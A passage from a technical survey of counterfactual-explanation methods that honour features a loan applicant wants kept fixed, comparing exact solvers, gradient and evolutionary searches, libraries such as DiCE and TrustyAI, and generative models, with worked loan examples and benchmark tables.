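No single change is enough, so the next run proves the list is complete. The last item changes every free feature, including the two in the item with the lowest objective value. It may still be useful, because an extra year in the job reduces the change the applicant needs elsewhere by $5,000.

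In one flipset from their credit experiment, one option for a refused customer was to raise the latest payment from $0 to $790. Another was to pay $515 and have one more month with a zero balance.

### The credit experiments

The main experiment, published in 2019, used data on 30,000 credit-card customers with 16 features. Ustun and colleagues trained nine logistic regression models to predict who would default on the next payment. The models differed in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The researchers assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns, and that education could only rise. They then ran the integer program for every customer whom a model refused. The solver took under 0.1 seconds to find the optimum or prove that there was none.

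The penalty had little effect on test error but a large one on recourse. Every refused customer had a way to get approved under weak penalties, but fewer did under stronger ones because the models gave weight to fewer of the features that people could change. Among those who still had recourse, the median customer had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20.

An auditor can find the cause by running the program twice, once with a given feature fixed and once with it free. This comparison showed that the lost recourse came from one immutable feature, which recorded whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, which a customer can change by waiting and paying on time. This change is up to the lender, since a user can choose which features to fix but cannot free an immutable one.

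A second experiment used data on 150,000 people and fixed age and number of dependents. One model learned from a representative sample and another from the same sample without anyone under 35. Both approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A 28-year-old had four alternatives under the first and one under the second. In a third experiment, with 1,000 German loan applicants, the cost differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though gender was not in the training data.

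### Logic formulas for non-linear models

The integer program uses a single weight for each feature across its whole range, which is accurate only for linear models. One could fit a linear model to the area around the applicant, but Ustun and colleagues point out that the real model may have a counterfactual even if this approximation has none. An exact search therefore has to encode the real model in full.

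Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, do this with logic. Their program, MACE, translates a trained model into a formula that is true exactly when a given input produces a given output. For a decision tree, the formula lists each path from root to leaf, with the conditions along it and the output at the end. For a neural network, it describes each neuron. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which becomes

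(output = z and z ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and z < 0)

Fixing feature j at its present value x̂_j adds the clause x_j = x̂_j, while allowing it only to rise adds x_j ≥ x̂_j instead. Another clause limits the distance to at most δ. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles formulas containing numbers and inequalities, then either returns values that satisfy the whole formula or proves that none exist.

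MACE finds the nearest counterfactual by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain its distance. In the loan example, the distance can be at most 4, since each of the four features contributes at most 1. With debt fixed, the solver finds a counterfactual within 2 but proves that there is none within 1. It then finds one within 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, but none within 1.0625. After these six checks, the smallest distance is known to lie between 1.0625 and 1.125, which agrees with the exact value of 1.10. It takes 10 checks to reduce the interval to a thousandth of its original length, and 17 to reduce it to a hundred-thousandth. If the user's fixed features rule out every counterfactual, the solver can prove this by running a check without the distance clause.

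In their 2019 experiments, Karimi and colleagues also measured how much fixing age increases the distance to the nearest counterfactual. They took 500 people whom a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, had classified as low earners. When distance was the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual altered age in 20% of cases, and fixing age doubled the distance in those cases on average. When distance was the number of features changed, the nearest counterfactual altered age in 13% of cases, and fixing age added only 9% to the distance, since a change of occupation or capital gains could often replace the change of age. When the search was limited to stored records and used the summed distance, the nearest suitable record had a different age in 92% of cases, and requiring the same age more than tripled the distance.

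Running time depended heavily on the model. With the summed distance and an accuracy of a thousandth, the search took 11 to 56 seconds on average for random forests, depending on the dataset. For a neural network with two layers of ten neurons, it took three minutes on the smallest dataset and nine and a half hours on the census data.

### Choosing which features to change

The logic problem is simpler if the search decides only which features change, not by how much. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, CEMSP, mainly for medical data, where many measurements have a known normal range. Each abnormal value either stays as it is or moves to the nearest end of its normal range. A candidate is then a list of true-or-false variables m_i, where m_i is true if feature i changes. The user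 fixes feature i by adding the clause "not m_i".

The search alternates between a solver for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which deals only in true and false, and the model:

1. The SAT solver proposes a set of features to change.
2. The program makes these changes and queries the model.
3. If the prediction is still the unwanted one, the program adds further features to the set for as long as that remains so. It then rules out the enlarged set and all its subsets.
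4. If the model gives the desired prediction, the program removes features that are not needed. It records the smaller set as a counterfactual and rules out every set that contains it.
5. The loop ends when no set is left.

In the loan example, suppose each free feature moves to the better end of its range, with debt fixed. Changing income alone fails, and also changing either of the other free features succeeds, so the program rules out income alone. It ends with three counterfactuals, one for each pair of free features. A flipset would also contain the change to all three features, but CEMSP rules this out because a pair is enough. The changes are larger than necessary. Moving income to 60 and the loan to 10 has a distance of 2, compared with 1.10 for the nearest counterfactual.

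CEMSP needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any model. It returns every minimal set if moving another feature into its normal range never makes the desired prediction less likely. A trained model may violate this condition, although Wang and colleagues consider it common sense in practice. If it does, the step that rules out subsets could discard a real counterfactual. An empty result shows only that moving features to the values CEMSP tries does not work.

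For one hepatitis patient with six abnormal blood values, the program found four minimal sets. Fixing bilirubin left three. Wang and colleagues report no running times, but the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of abnormal features, up to 252 for 10 features and 184,756 for 20.

### Tree ensembles

Exact search also works on random forests and on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, encode these models as a mixed-integer program, which combines whole-number and continuous variables. Their program, OCEAN, needs one yes-or-no variable for each level of each tree to indicate whether the counterfactual goes left or right there. For 100 trees with five levels of splits, that makes 500 variables. Earlier encodings used one for every leaf, which would be up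 to 3,200 here, plus more for the feature values. OCEAN also includes constraints to ensure that a single set of feature values fits the chosen path in every tree.

CPCF, the program introduced in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, uses constraint programming, in which each variable has a list of possible values and the solver repeatedly deletes values that contradict a constraint. If the trees split income only at 45 and 52, changing income between these thresholds does not affect the prediction, so income needs only three possible values, one for each interval. Each leaf can be reached only when the features fall in certain intervals, and the scores of the reached leaves must add up to a total that gives the desired class. Unlike the grids in the previous section, these intervals lose no accuracy, because their boundaries are the model's own thresholds.

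A fixed feature has only one possible value from the start, so the solver can delete every leaf on the wrong side of a split on that feature. These deletions may also rule out values of other features.

A third encoding uses maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), in which hard clauses must hold and soft clauses carry a penalty if violated. The hard clauses describe the trees and the desired prediction. The soft clauses are satisfied when each feature keeps its present value, and the penalties for violating them add up to the distance. Making a feature's soft clauses hard therefore fixes the feature at that value.

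The 2026 comparison ran all three methods and MACE on ten datasets. MaxSAT was fastest on forests in which each tree casts a single vote. CPCF was fastest when trees contribute numerical scores, as they do in most current software. Its median time per dataset was 1.4 to 11.6 seconds on forests of 100 trees, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of that gap came from setting up the problem, which a lender could do once and reuse for many applicants. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons. All these runs left every feature free. Fixing features makes the programs smaller, but the comparison did not measure how much time this saves.

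The same programs can also include rules learned from data, an approach called optimisation with constraint learning. A lender may have no formula for a realistic applicant, but it can train a second model to recognise one and encode that model as another constraint. Both OCEAN and CPCF can add an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual cases from the rest in few splits. The solver then accepts only candidates that take enough splits to separate. Every answer satisfies the learned rule, and fixed features work as before, but the search takes longer, with CPCF's median times rising to between 9.3 and 43.4 seconds.

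### Neural networks, and what else must stay the same

A mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU neuron with one binary variable. The program splits the neuron's weighted input into a positive and a negative part, the binary variable forces one of them to be zero, and the positive part is the output. Each neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so a network with 24 neurons has about 17 million possible patterns. The solver can rule out most of them in groups, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

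Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use this encoding for networks and MaxSAT for boosted trees. Their program finds a minimal set of features to change instead of minimizing distance. It starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, freeing a feature again if fixing it means the prediction can no longer change. Every feature left free at the end is needed to change the prediction.

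Features that the user fixes can start out fixed. In the loan example with debt fixed, the program might try fixing income next. Years in the job and the loan can still supply 16 points together, so income stays fixed. Neither of those two is enough alone, so both remain free, and the counterfactual changes the loan and the years in the job. Trying the features in another order would give another pair. The number of checks grows linearly with the number of features, though each check can be hard.

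A second pass identifies which unchanged features the advice has to mention, information that Ustun and colleagues acknowledge their flipsets leave out. Starting from the counterfactual, the program releases the unchanged features one at a time and checks whether the new prediction holds for every value the released features could take. Any feature that fails this check must stay as it is. For instance, with an income of 60 and a loan of 25, the applicant scores 1.5. Starting a new job would subtract 4 points, so the advice has to include staying in the current one, a warning that the woman in Barocas and colleagues' example never received.

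Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, and it finished every time. The median counterfactual changed one feature. A median of seven other features had to stay the same for boosted trees, and 17 for networks. On average, 58% of all features could take any value in the boosted trees without undoing the new prediction, but only 17% could in the networks. Advice based on a network therefore has to list many features that must stay the same, including many that the user might not have thought to fix.

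Listing every counterfactual that changes the fewest features is much harder. For the tree models, 428 of the 3,755 searches did not finish within five minutes, and one completed search found 17,697 equally near counterfactuals.

### How long exact search takes

| Method | Model | What it finds | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues, 2019 | logistic regression, 16 features | cheapest change on a grid | under 0.1 s |
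| MACE, 2019 | network with 20 hidden neurons | nearest counterfactual, to within a thousandth | 3 minutes to 9.5 hours (means) |
| OCEAN, as run in 2026 | forest of 100 trees | nearest counterfactual | 5.8 to 61.9 s (medians) |
| CPCF, 2026 | forest of 100 trees | nearest counterfactual | 1.4 to 11.6 s (medians) |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026 | boosted trees, 50 per class | minimal set, and what must stay the same | 2.1 s (mean) |
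| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026 | network with 24 hidden neurons | minimal set, and what must stay the same | 0.3 s (mean) |

The two rows for networks do not measure progress on the same task, because a minimal set is easier to find than the nearest counterfactual, and the computers and datasets also differ. The rows do show that exact reasoning about a small network no longer has to take hours. However, the networks tested in 2026 had at most 1,121 parameters, so these times are weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

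For tabular models of the kind lenders use, a wait of a few seconds is usually acceptable, and faster methods can give results far from optimal. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* cites cases in which approximate searches returned changes more than ten times as large as necessary. CPCF and OCEAN can also stop early and report the best counterfactual so far, together with a lower bound on the distance. In the loan example, if the search stopped with a candidate at distance 1.25 and a lower bound of 1.10, the applicant would know that no permitted alternative could be more than 12% nearer.

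## Gradient, random and evolutionary search with some features frozen

When exact solvers are too slow or cannot access the model's formula, most programs start from one or more candidates and improve them step by step. These searches are usually fast, but they can miss the nearest counterfactual, or find none even when one exists.

A search program can keep a feature fixed by never changing it. It can also penalize candidates that change the feature, or it can let every feature change and afterwards either reset the fixed ones or discard the candidates that changed them.

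### Masked gradient steps

With the mask m, each step of gradient descent on a loss L becomes

x′ ← x′ − η · m ⊙ ∇L(x′)

Here ∇L(x′) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, η is the step size, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask sets the entries for fixed features to zero, so those features do not change.

Another option is to take the ordinary step and then reset the fixed features to their original values. For plain gradient descent, this gives exactly the same path as setting the fixed features' gradient entries to zero. If both versions are at the same point, with the fixed features at their original values, they compute the same gradient and subtract η times the slope from each free feature. Both also leave each fixed feature at its original value, one by subtracting zero and the other by undoing its change. They therefore reach the same next point,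 and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

In the loan example, let u be the change in a feature divided by the width of its range, so that 1 means the largest permitted change. The score is then

score = −11 + 10 · u_income + 20 · u_debt + 6 · u_years + 10 · u_loan

In this example, the loss is the number of missing points, with distance left out for simplicity. With a step size of 0.01, each step adds 0.1 to u_income and u_loan, 0.06 to u_years and 0.2 to u_debt. After two steps the applicant has an income of 44, a debt of 12, 2.36 years in the job and a loan of 26, and the score is 1.72. With debt masked, the search takes five steps and ends at an income of 50, 2.9 years in the job and a loan of 20, with a score of 0.8. This counterfactual is valid, but its distance is 1.30, compared with 1.10 for the nearest valid one that keeps debt fixed.

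The two versions can differ in other settings. If the search starts from a random point, the program must first copy the original values into the fixed features, or the mask will hold them at their random starting values. Some programs divide each step by the length of the whole gradient. In the loan example, that length is 25.2 with debt included and 15.4 without it, so resetting debt after the scaled step moves the free features 61% as far as masking it before the scaling.

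Resetting is easy to extend to features restricted to a range, because the program can move any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. Categorical features need more care, because the mask has to cover every column that encodes a given feature.

CounterfactualExplanations.jl, a 2023 software package by Altmeyer and colleagues, lets the user specify whether each feature can increase, decrease, do both or do neither. In one example with two features, they fix the first, and the search ends without reaching the desired class. A gradient search cannot show whether changing the second feature could never have reached that class or whether the search stopped too early.

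### Penalties

A penalty makes changes to a fixed feature more expensive without ruling them out. Suppose the program minimises

distance + μ · u_debt

over all approved candidates in the loan example. Without the penalty, debt adds 20 points per unit of distance, while income and the loan add 10. With it, debt adds 20/(1 + μ) points per unit of the new objective. If μ is below 1, the cheapest answer is still to pay off $11,000. If μ is above 1, the cheapest answer changes income and the loan and leaves debt alone, as a hard constraint would. In a complex model, nobody knows in advance how large μ has to be.

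A squared penalty, μ · u_debt², never quite holds debt fixed, because its slope is zero at the original value and a small first repayment adds almost nothing to the objective. With μ = 10, the optimal counterfactual includes a repayment of $1,000, and with μ = 100 a repayment of $100. Resetting debt afterwards would not fix this, because the optimal counterfactual lies exactly on the decision boundary and restoring even $100 of debt leaves the applicant 0.1 points short.

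Penalties also behave differently from hard constraints when no counterfactual satisfies the constraints. If the applicant fixes debt, years in the job and the loan, changing income alone leaves them one point short, and a search with a hard constraint finds nothing. A search that requires validity and puts equal penalties on the three fixed features returns an income of 60 and a debt of 19, however large the penalties are. The applicant may find it helpful to learn that a repayment of $1,000 would be enough, but the program should indicate that this answer breaks the constraint.

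### Resetting or filtering at the end

Resetting fixed features only once, at the end of the search, is much riskier than resetting them after every step. With nothing fixed, the nearest counterfactual in the loan example lowers debt by $11,000, which raises the score from −11 to 0. If the applicant wanted debt fixed and the program restores it only at the end, the score returns to −11 and the result is the original application. A valid answer with debt fixed exists at an income of 60 and a loan of 28, but the search missed it because lowering debt required a smaller change. When a program resets debt after every step, the next gradient reflects the points still missing, and the search makes them up through other features.

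Filtering avoids invalid results, provided the program has checked each candidate against the model, but it can leave few results or none. MATLAB, a commercial package for numerical computing, added a *counterfactuals* function in its R2026a release. The function, which is unrelated to the R package of the same name, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the candidates tested so far and uses it to choose the next one. The documentation shows ten counterfactuals for a company with a poor credit rating. Eight change the ratio of the company's market value to its debt. If the company wanted that ratio fixed, filtering would leave two, and the nearer one has a distance of 1.18, compared with 0.12 for the best of the ten. The nearer one changes only the ratio of sales to assets, and it gets the good rating with room to spare. A smaller change would therefore probably be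 enough, but a filter can only choose among candidates that the search has produced.

In 2020, Mothilal and colleagues filtered counterfactuals for a model of US incomes, discarding those that lowered a person's education or raised it without raising age. Over a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke one of these rules, and for people who already had advanced degrees the share was about half. They noted that building the rules into the search would be more efficient, but left this for future work.

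### DiCE

DiCE looks for k counterfactuals c_1 to c_k together. The gradient version that Mothilal and colleagues introduced minimises

(1/k) · sum of yloss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) · sum of dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first term measures how far each candidate is from the desired output y, and the second is the average distance from the original input. The third rewards diversity. K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, whose entries are

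K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

and det(K) is its determinant, a number that is near zero when some of the counterfactuals are nearly identical. For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

With debt fixed in the loan example, suppose the first counterfactual is an income of 60 and a loan of 28. The second could be an income of 58 with a loan of 26, or an income of 42 with a loan of 10. All three are at a distance of 1.10 from the applicant, so the second term is the same for either pair. Under the example's distance measure, the diversity term is 0.31 for the first option and 0.87 for the second. The pair with the second option therefore scores better under DiCE, and it gives the applicant a choice between earning more and borrowing less. Fixing features reduces this choice, because a fixed feature adds nothing to the distance between counterfactuals.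 If only debt were free, the two counterfactuals could differ only in the size of the repayment.

For yloss, DiCE uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z · logit), where the logit is the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability, and z is 1 or −1 depending on the desired class. The loss is zero once the score is at least 1 past the threshold. A squared loss would keep pushing the probability towards 1 and so lead to larger changes than the person needs. The hinge loss also adds a small safety margin. If the loan score were a logit, DiCE would aim for a debt of 8 instead of 9.

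The search starts from random points and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps. It treats each option of a categorical feature as a number between 0 and 1, adds a penalty if these numbers do not sum to 1, and picks the option with the largest number at the end. It then undoes small changes to continuous features one at a time, checking the output each time, as long as the model still gives the desired result. The check makes this safe for features the user would merely prefer to leave unchanged, but it would not help with a fixed feature, which the program has to restore even if the prediction changes back.

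In their 2020 experiments, Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on four datasets without fixing any features. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, even when they requested ten per person.

DiCE users can list the features that may vary and set permitted ranges. The current library also works on models without gradients, through random sampling, a genetic algorithm, or a lookup of stored records. The documentation page *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* runs all three on a model of US incomes. One example is a single 27-year-old man with a school education, a manual job and a 40-hour week, whom the model classifies as a low earner.

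| Search | Restriction | Requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| genetic | none | 4 | 4, all with more education and a marriage |
| genetic | age, marital status, race and gender fixed | 2 | 2, with a degree, an office job and 70 or 71 hours a week |
| random | the same | 4 | 2, with more education, an office job and 71 or 73 hours a week |
| stored records | marital status, race and gender fixed | 4 | 1 |
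| stored records | age 30 to 50, hours 40 to 60 | 5 | none |
| random | age 22 to 50, hours 40 to 60 | 4 | 4 rows, one of which leaves the prediction unchanged |

With marital status fixed, both the genetic and the random search returned counterfactuals with very long working hours instead. The empty result is due to the age range rather than a lack of high earners. The range excludes the man's present age of 27, so every counterfactual would have had to make him at least three years older. The last row shows that a user should run each returned counterfactual through the model again, even if the library lists it as a success.

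### Random and evolutionary search

Random search is the easiest method to restrict. The program copies the fixed features from the original input and draws new values only for the free ones. Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. It keeps the best, changes some of their values at random (mutation), mixes the values of different candidates (crossover), and repeats.

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) describes an evolutionary search that works with any model that returns predictions. Each feature i has a set W_i of permitted values, and every candidate takes one value from each set. To fix a feature, the user reduces its set to the single value x_i. Mutation can then select only x_i, and crossover can only swap x_i for itself, so every candidate satisfies the constraint.

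The search starts with an initial population of random points that already have the desired prediction. A candidate's fitness is 1 divided by its distance from the original input, so later generations move closer to that input. The search discards candidates that lose the desired prediction. Fixing features can make the initial population hard to fill. On the loan grid used earlier, the share of approved points falls from 91% with nothing fixed to 30% with debt and the loan fixed. If years in the job are fixed as well, the lender approves none of the points, and the search can't start.

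For one person at high risk of diabetes, an unconstrained run of CERTIFAI lowered body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is dangerously low. With constraints, it lowered blood glucose from 115 to 71 instead. Sharma and colleagues also ran the search with race or gender fixed and then free for 100 people whom a model had classified as low earners, and they print three of the cases. Fixing race increased the distance to the counterfactual by 38% in one case and not at all in another, and fixing gender increased it by 51% in the third. They treat the increases as evidence that the model was unfair to those people. But CERTIFAI finds a good counterfactual that may not be the nearest, so part of each difference may come from the search itself, and repeated runs would show how much.

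GeCo, by Schleich and colleagues, starts with a population of copies of the original input, each with one feature or one group of related features changed. Most of these copies may still have the unwanted prediction. The user writes rules such as "gender in the counterfactual equals gender in the input". Before the search begins, GeCo inserts the person's own values into these rules and deletes every value that breaks a rule about a single feature, so a fixed feature keeps only its original value.

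The search then repeats four steps:

1. Mutation changes one more feature in each candidate, choosing more often the values that are common in the data.
2. Crossover takes the best candidates from two groups that changed different features, and combines their changes.
3. If a combination breaks a rule that links features, GeCo repairs it. For instance, it raises the age of a candidate who has gained a degree.
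4. GeCo keeps the best 100 candidates. It ranks every valid candidate above every invalid one, and ranks valid ones by distance.

The search stops when the best five candidates are all valid and no new candidate displaces any of them. In the loan example with debt fixed, no single change is enough, so every candidate in the first population is invalid. Crossover can then combine an income of 60 with a loan of 25 to produce a valid candidate.

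Repairing a candidate usually wastes less work than rejecting it, but the repair takes time. GeCo loses some of the speed it gained from the simpler rules when it has to apply rules that link features. Fixing features leaves an evolutionary search fewer values to try, but it can also slow the search down because valid combinations may become rarer. In DiCE's documentation, the genetic search took about eight seconds for two people with four features fixed and about three seconds with none fixed, although the restricted run had to find only half as many counterfactuals.

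GeCo also saves time by computing parts of the model in advance. For candidates that change only age, it can treat all other features as constants and simplify the model. The same technique suits features that the user fixes, since they stay constant for the whole search. But it requires access to the model's code, and in a fully connected neural network it simplifies only the first layer.

In Schleich and colleagues' 2021 experiments with single decision trees, GeCo found a counterfactual for all 5,000 cases on each of two datasets. They compared it with a simpler search that repeatedly picks a random feature, tries five permitted values and keeps the best. The simpler search found nothing in 1.5% of cases on one dataset and 2.4% on the other, although counterfactuals existed in all of those cases. Schleich and colleagues also wrote their own version of CERTIFAI, which took 5.6 times as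 long as GeCo. Their version filled the first population from stored records, so it failed whenever no record satisfied the constraints.

### TrustyAI and its scores

Many automated decisions come from a mixture of written rules and trained models, often with no training data at hand. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, present software for such systems. It hands the search to OptaPlanner, a general program for planning and scheduling problems, which gives each candidate several scores. The hard scores count against a candidate if

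- its output differs from the desired one,
- it changes features that the user marked as immutable, or
- the model's confidence is below a chosen level.

A candidate is acceptable only if all its hard scores are zero. The soft scores, which penalize distance and the number of changed features, rank the acceptable candidates.

The solver first builds a starting candidate and then usually applies tabu search. This method tests small changes to the current candidate and makes the best one, while a list of recent moves prevents it from going back and forth. In the loan example with debt fixed, changing debt to 9 gets approval but breaks the rule on fixed features. Raising only income, to 60, respects the rule but does not get approval. Raising income to 60 and lowering the loan to 28 does both. The search may pass through unacceptable candidates, so if it runs out of time, the user has to check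 that the final candidate's hard scores are zero.

Without training data, the software does not rescale distances, and this can change the advice. If money is in thousands of dollars, one more year in the job adds as much distance as a $1,000 change. With debt fixed, the nearest answer in the loan example is then three more years in the job and $10,000 more income, at an unscaled distance of 13. The answer that was nearest before, with an income of $60,000 and a loan of $28,000, has an unscaled distance of 22.

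### Options in current libraries

The programs express fixed features in different ways:

| Program | How the user fixes a feature | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | leaves it off the list of features to vary | ranges for continuous features |
| CounterfactualExplanations.jl, 2023 version | marks its direction of change as "none" | upward or downward changes only |
| GeCo | writes a rule that its value stays equal | one-way changes and rules linking features |
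| TrustyAI | marks it as immutable | ranges, and lists of categories |

The 2023 version of CounterfactualExplanations.jl did not yet apply these settings when it searched inside a generative model instead of searching the features directly. MATLAB's function can limit how many features change. A limit of two may suit someone who wants simple advice, but it does not keep any particular feature at its current value.

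### UFCE: ranges chosen by the user

In UFCE, a 2024 method by Suffian and colleagues, the user sets a lower and an upper limit on how much each feature may change, and fixes a feature by leaving it out. A separate list protects features that nobody should be told to change, such as family size.

UFCE next finds the applicant's neighbourhood, the stored records that have the desired outcome and lie within a certain radius of the original input. It uses a KD-tree, a data structure that finds nearby points without measuring the distance to every record. If a user's limit lies beyond the values in the neighbourhood, UFCE tightens it. For example, if the loan applicant allows an income of up to 60 but no approved neighbour earns more than 55, the search for combined changes stops at 55.

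To decide which features to change together, UFCE computes the mutual information of each pair:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value is. The formula gives how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other. This amount is zero if the features are independent, and unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. UFCE sorts the pairs by this amount, from highest to lowest.

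It then runs three searches. The first changes one feature at a time. For a numeric feature, the search tries the middle of the permitted range. If that candidate succeeds, the search continues in the half with smaller changes, and otherwise in the other half. For debt in the loan example, it would try 10, which fails, then 5, which succeeds, then values between them, approaching 9. Halving works well if larger changes never make approval less likely. For a yes-or-no feature, the search tries the other value.

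The second search goes through the feature pairs in order. For each pair, it picks a value for the first feature and uses a model trained on the data to predict the second from all the other features. The third search adds another feature from the user's list to the best pairs and predicts its value as well. In all three searches, a candidate succeeds only if it gets the desired output and passes an outlier test, which compares the density of the data around the candidate with the density around its neighbours. UFCE recommends the nearest successful candidate.

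Predicting the second feature helps keep the combination realistic, but it can cause the search to miss valid answers. Suppose people with higher incomes usually ask for larger loans. For an income of 60, the prediction might be a loan of 40, which is above the applicant's limit of 30, so UFCE rejects it. An income of 60 with a loan of 28 would have been approved, but the search for pairs tries that combination only if the predicted loan is 28.

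Suffian and colleagues tested the method on 50 cases from a bank-loan dataset, using a logistic regression model. They first capped the increase in each numerical feature at 20% of its median absolute deviation, then raised the cap to 100% in four steps. For income, whose median absolute deviation was 50.1, the cap rose from about 10 to about 50. They counted a result as feasible if it was valid, passed the outlier test and followed the user's feedback.

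| Width of ranges | UFCE, one feature | UFCE, two features | UFCE, three features | DiCE given the ranges | DiCE checked afterwards | Integer program checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 36% | 60% | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% | 42% | 74% | 38% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 24% | 58% | 88% | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| 80% | 34% | 74% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 20% |
| 100% | 38% | 88% | 96% | 56% | 16% | 16% |

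Suffian and colleagues did not give the ranges to Ustun and colleagues' integer program or to the plain version of DiCE, and only checked afterwards whether the results fell within them. The low figures for these two methods are therefore weak evidence of how well either would work with the same information. The two DiCE columns give a useful comparison between constraining a search and checking its results later. Giving DiCE the ranges raised its average from 12.8% to 43.2%.

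Much of UFCE's lead over DiCE with the ranges may come from its outlier test and not from its use of mutual information. UFCE applies this test during its search, and the evaluation uses the same kind of test, but DiCE does not apply one. At the narrowest ranges, 25 of DiCE's 50 results followed the feedback, but only 15 passed the outlier test. A version of UFCE that chose its pairs at random would separate the two effects. UFCE's three-feature version was also the slowest, at 1.10 seconds per counterfactual, compared with 0.61 for DiCE with the ranges.

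Suffian and colleagues repeated the test ten times with random upper limits. On average, 88.2% of the three-feature version's results were feasible, compared with 39.2% for DiCE with the ranges. The advantage varied by dataset. In a comparison on five datasets, with ranges at 50% of the median absolute deviation, the three-feature version scored 18 for feasibility on film data and DiCE scored 17. On a medical dataset, the versions that changed one or two features did slightly better than the one that changed three.

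A program simulated all the user feedback in these experiments. It listed every feature as changeable, so the experiment varied the width of the permitted ranges, not the number of fixed features. These two kinds of restriction can have very different effects. In the loan example, the largest permitted changes add 46 points in total, and the applicant needs 11. Cutting every range to a fifth of its width leaves 9.2 points, so no counterfactual remains. Fixing debt alone leaves 26 points, which is enough. The rise from 60% to 96% therefore cannot be used to predict how often UFCE would succeed for someone who fixes one, three or five features. To measure that, an experiment would have to keep the ranges constant and fix more features at each step, preferably features that real applicants chose to fix.

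## Generative models that take the list of fixed features as input

Grid, exact and evolutionary searches start over for each applicant. A generative model is a neural network that learns from many records how to produce new ones. The lender trains it once, and for each applicant it then takes the original input and a desired output and returns a counterfactual in a fraction of a second, often in a single pass.

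A generator that serves every applicant must handle every mask, meaning every list of fixed features. The four features in the loan example allow 15 masks that leave at least one feature free, but 20 features allow about a million, too many for a lender to train a separate generator for each. Early generators had a single mask built in. Recent ones take the mask as an extra input or apply it during generation.

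### Generators with a preset list

C-CHVAE, a method from 2020, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a record into a short code and a decoder turns codes back into records. According to *Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2026), C-CHVAE conditions the autoencoder on the immutable features and then searches among the codes for a counterfactual. Such a network treats immutable and free features differently, so moving a feature such as debt from one group to the other requires retraining it.

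MCCE (2024) samples the free features from a distribution conditioned on the immutable ones, so a new list of fixed features needs a new distribution. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) tested MCCE on four datasets with every feature divided into a few bins, and between 31% and 61% of MCCE's counterfactuals were valid.

CounteRGAN (2022) is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce records that are hard to tell from real ones, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart. *Flexible Counterfactual Explanations with Generative Models* (Hellemans, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) explains that CounteRGAN automatically undoes any change to an immutable feature, but uses the same list of immutable features for everyone. A user cannot simply add a feature to the list afterwards, because undoing the change to that feature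 can bring back the refusal, as restoring debt did in the loan example.

*FCx* (2026) still uses a preset list of immutable attributes. It introduces a variational autoencoder that generates only the other attributes and copies the immutable ones from the original input before querying the model.

### FCEGAN: a template for each user

FCEGAN, the GAN that Hellemans and colleagues introduced in 2025, receives the original input together with a template. The template is a copy of the original in which the free features are blank and the desired decision replaces the present one. For the loan applicant who fixes debt, the two inputs are:

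| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Loan requested | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 40 | 20 | 2 | 30 | refused |
| Template | blank | 20 | blank | blank | approved |

No user is present during training, so the program makes up the templates. For each record it frees a random share of the features and blanks them. The generator therefore practises with many different masks, some of which leave little room for change. It outputs a value for every feature, including the fixed ones, and up to four losses then measure how good the output is:

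1. The first discriminator compares it with original inputs, which keeps the counterfactual close to where it started.
2. The second discriminator compares it with real records that have the desired prediction.
3. The divergence loss grows with the size of the changes to the free features.
4. The classifier loss grows as the model's prediction for the output moves away from the desired one.

The two discriminators pull in different directions, since one favours records that look like refused applicants and the other favours records that look like approved ones. Hellemans and colleagues give them equal weight. The divergence loss is

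L_div = (λ_m / n) · [d_cont + d_cat]

where n is the number of features, λ_m is a weight, d_cont is the mean squared difference of the continuous free features and d_cat is a cross-entropy, which penalises changes of category. As in the law-school experiment, squaring spreads the change over more features. With debt fixed, the nearest counterfactual in the loan example is an income of 60 and a loan of 28, and its squared changes, as shares of each range, add up to 1.01. An income of about 49.3, 2.8 years in the job and a loan of about 20.7 also reach the threshold, and their squared changes add up to only 0.51. A generator with a strong divergence loss would lean towards the second answer, although it asks the applicant to change three things.

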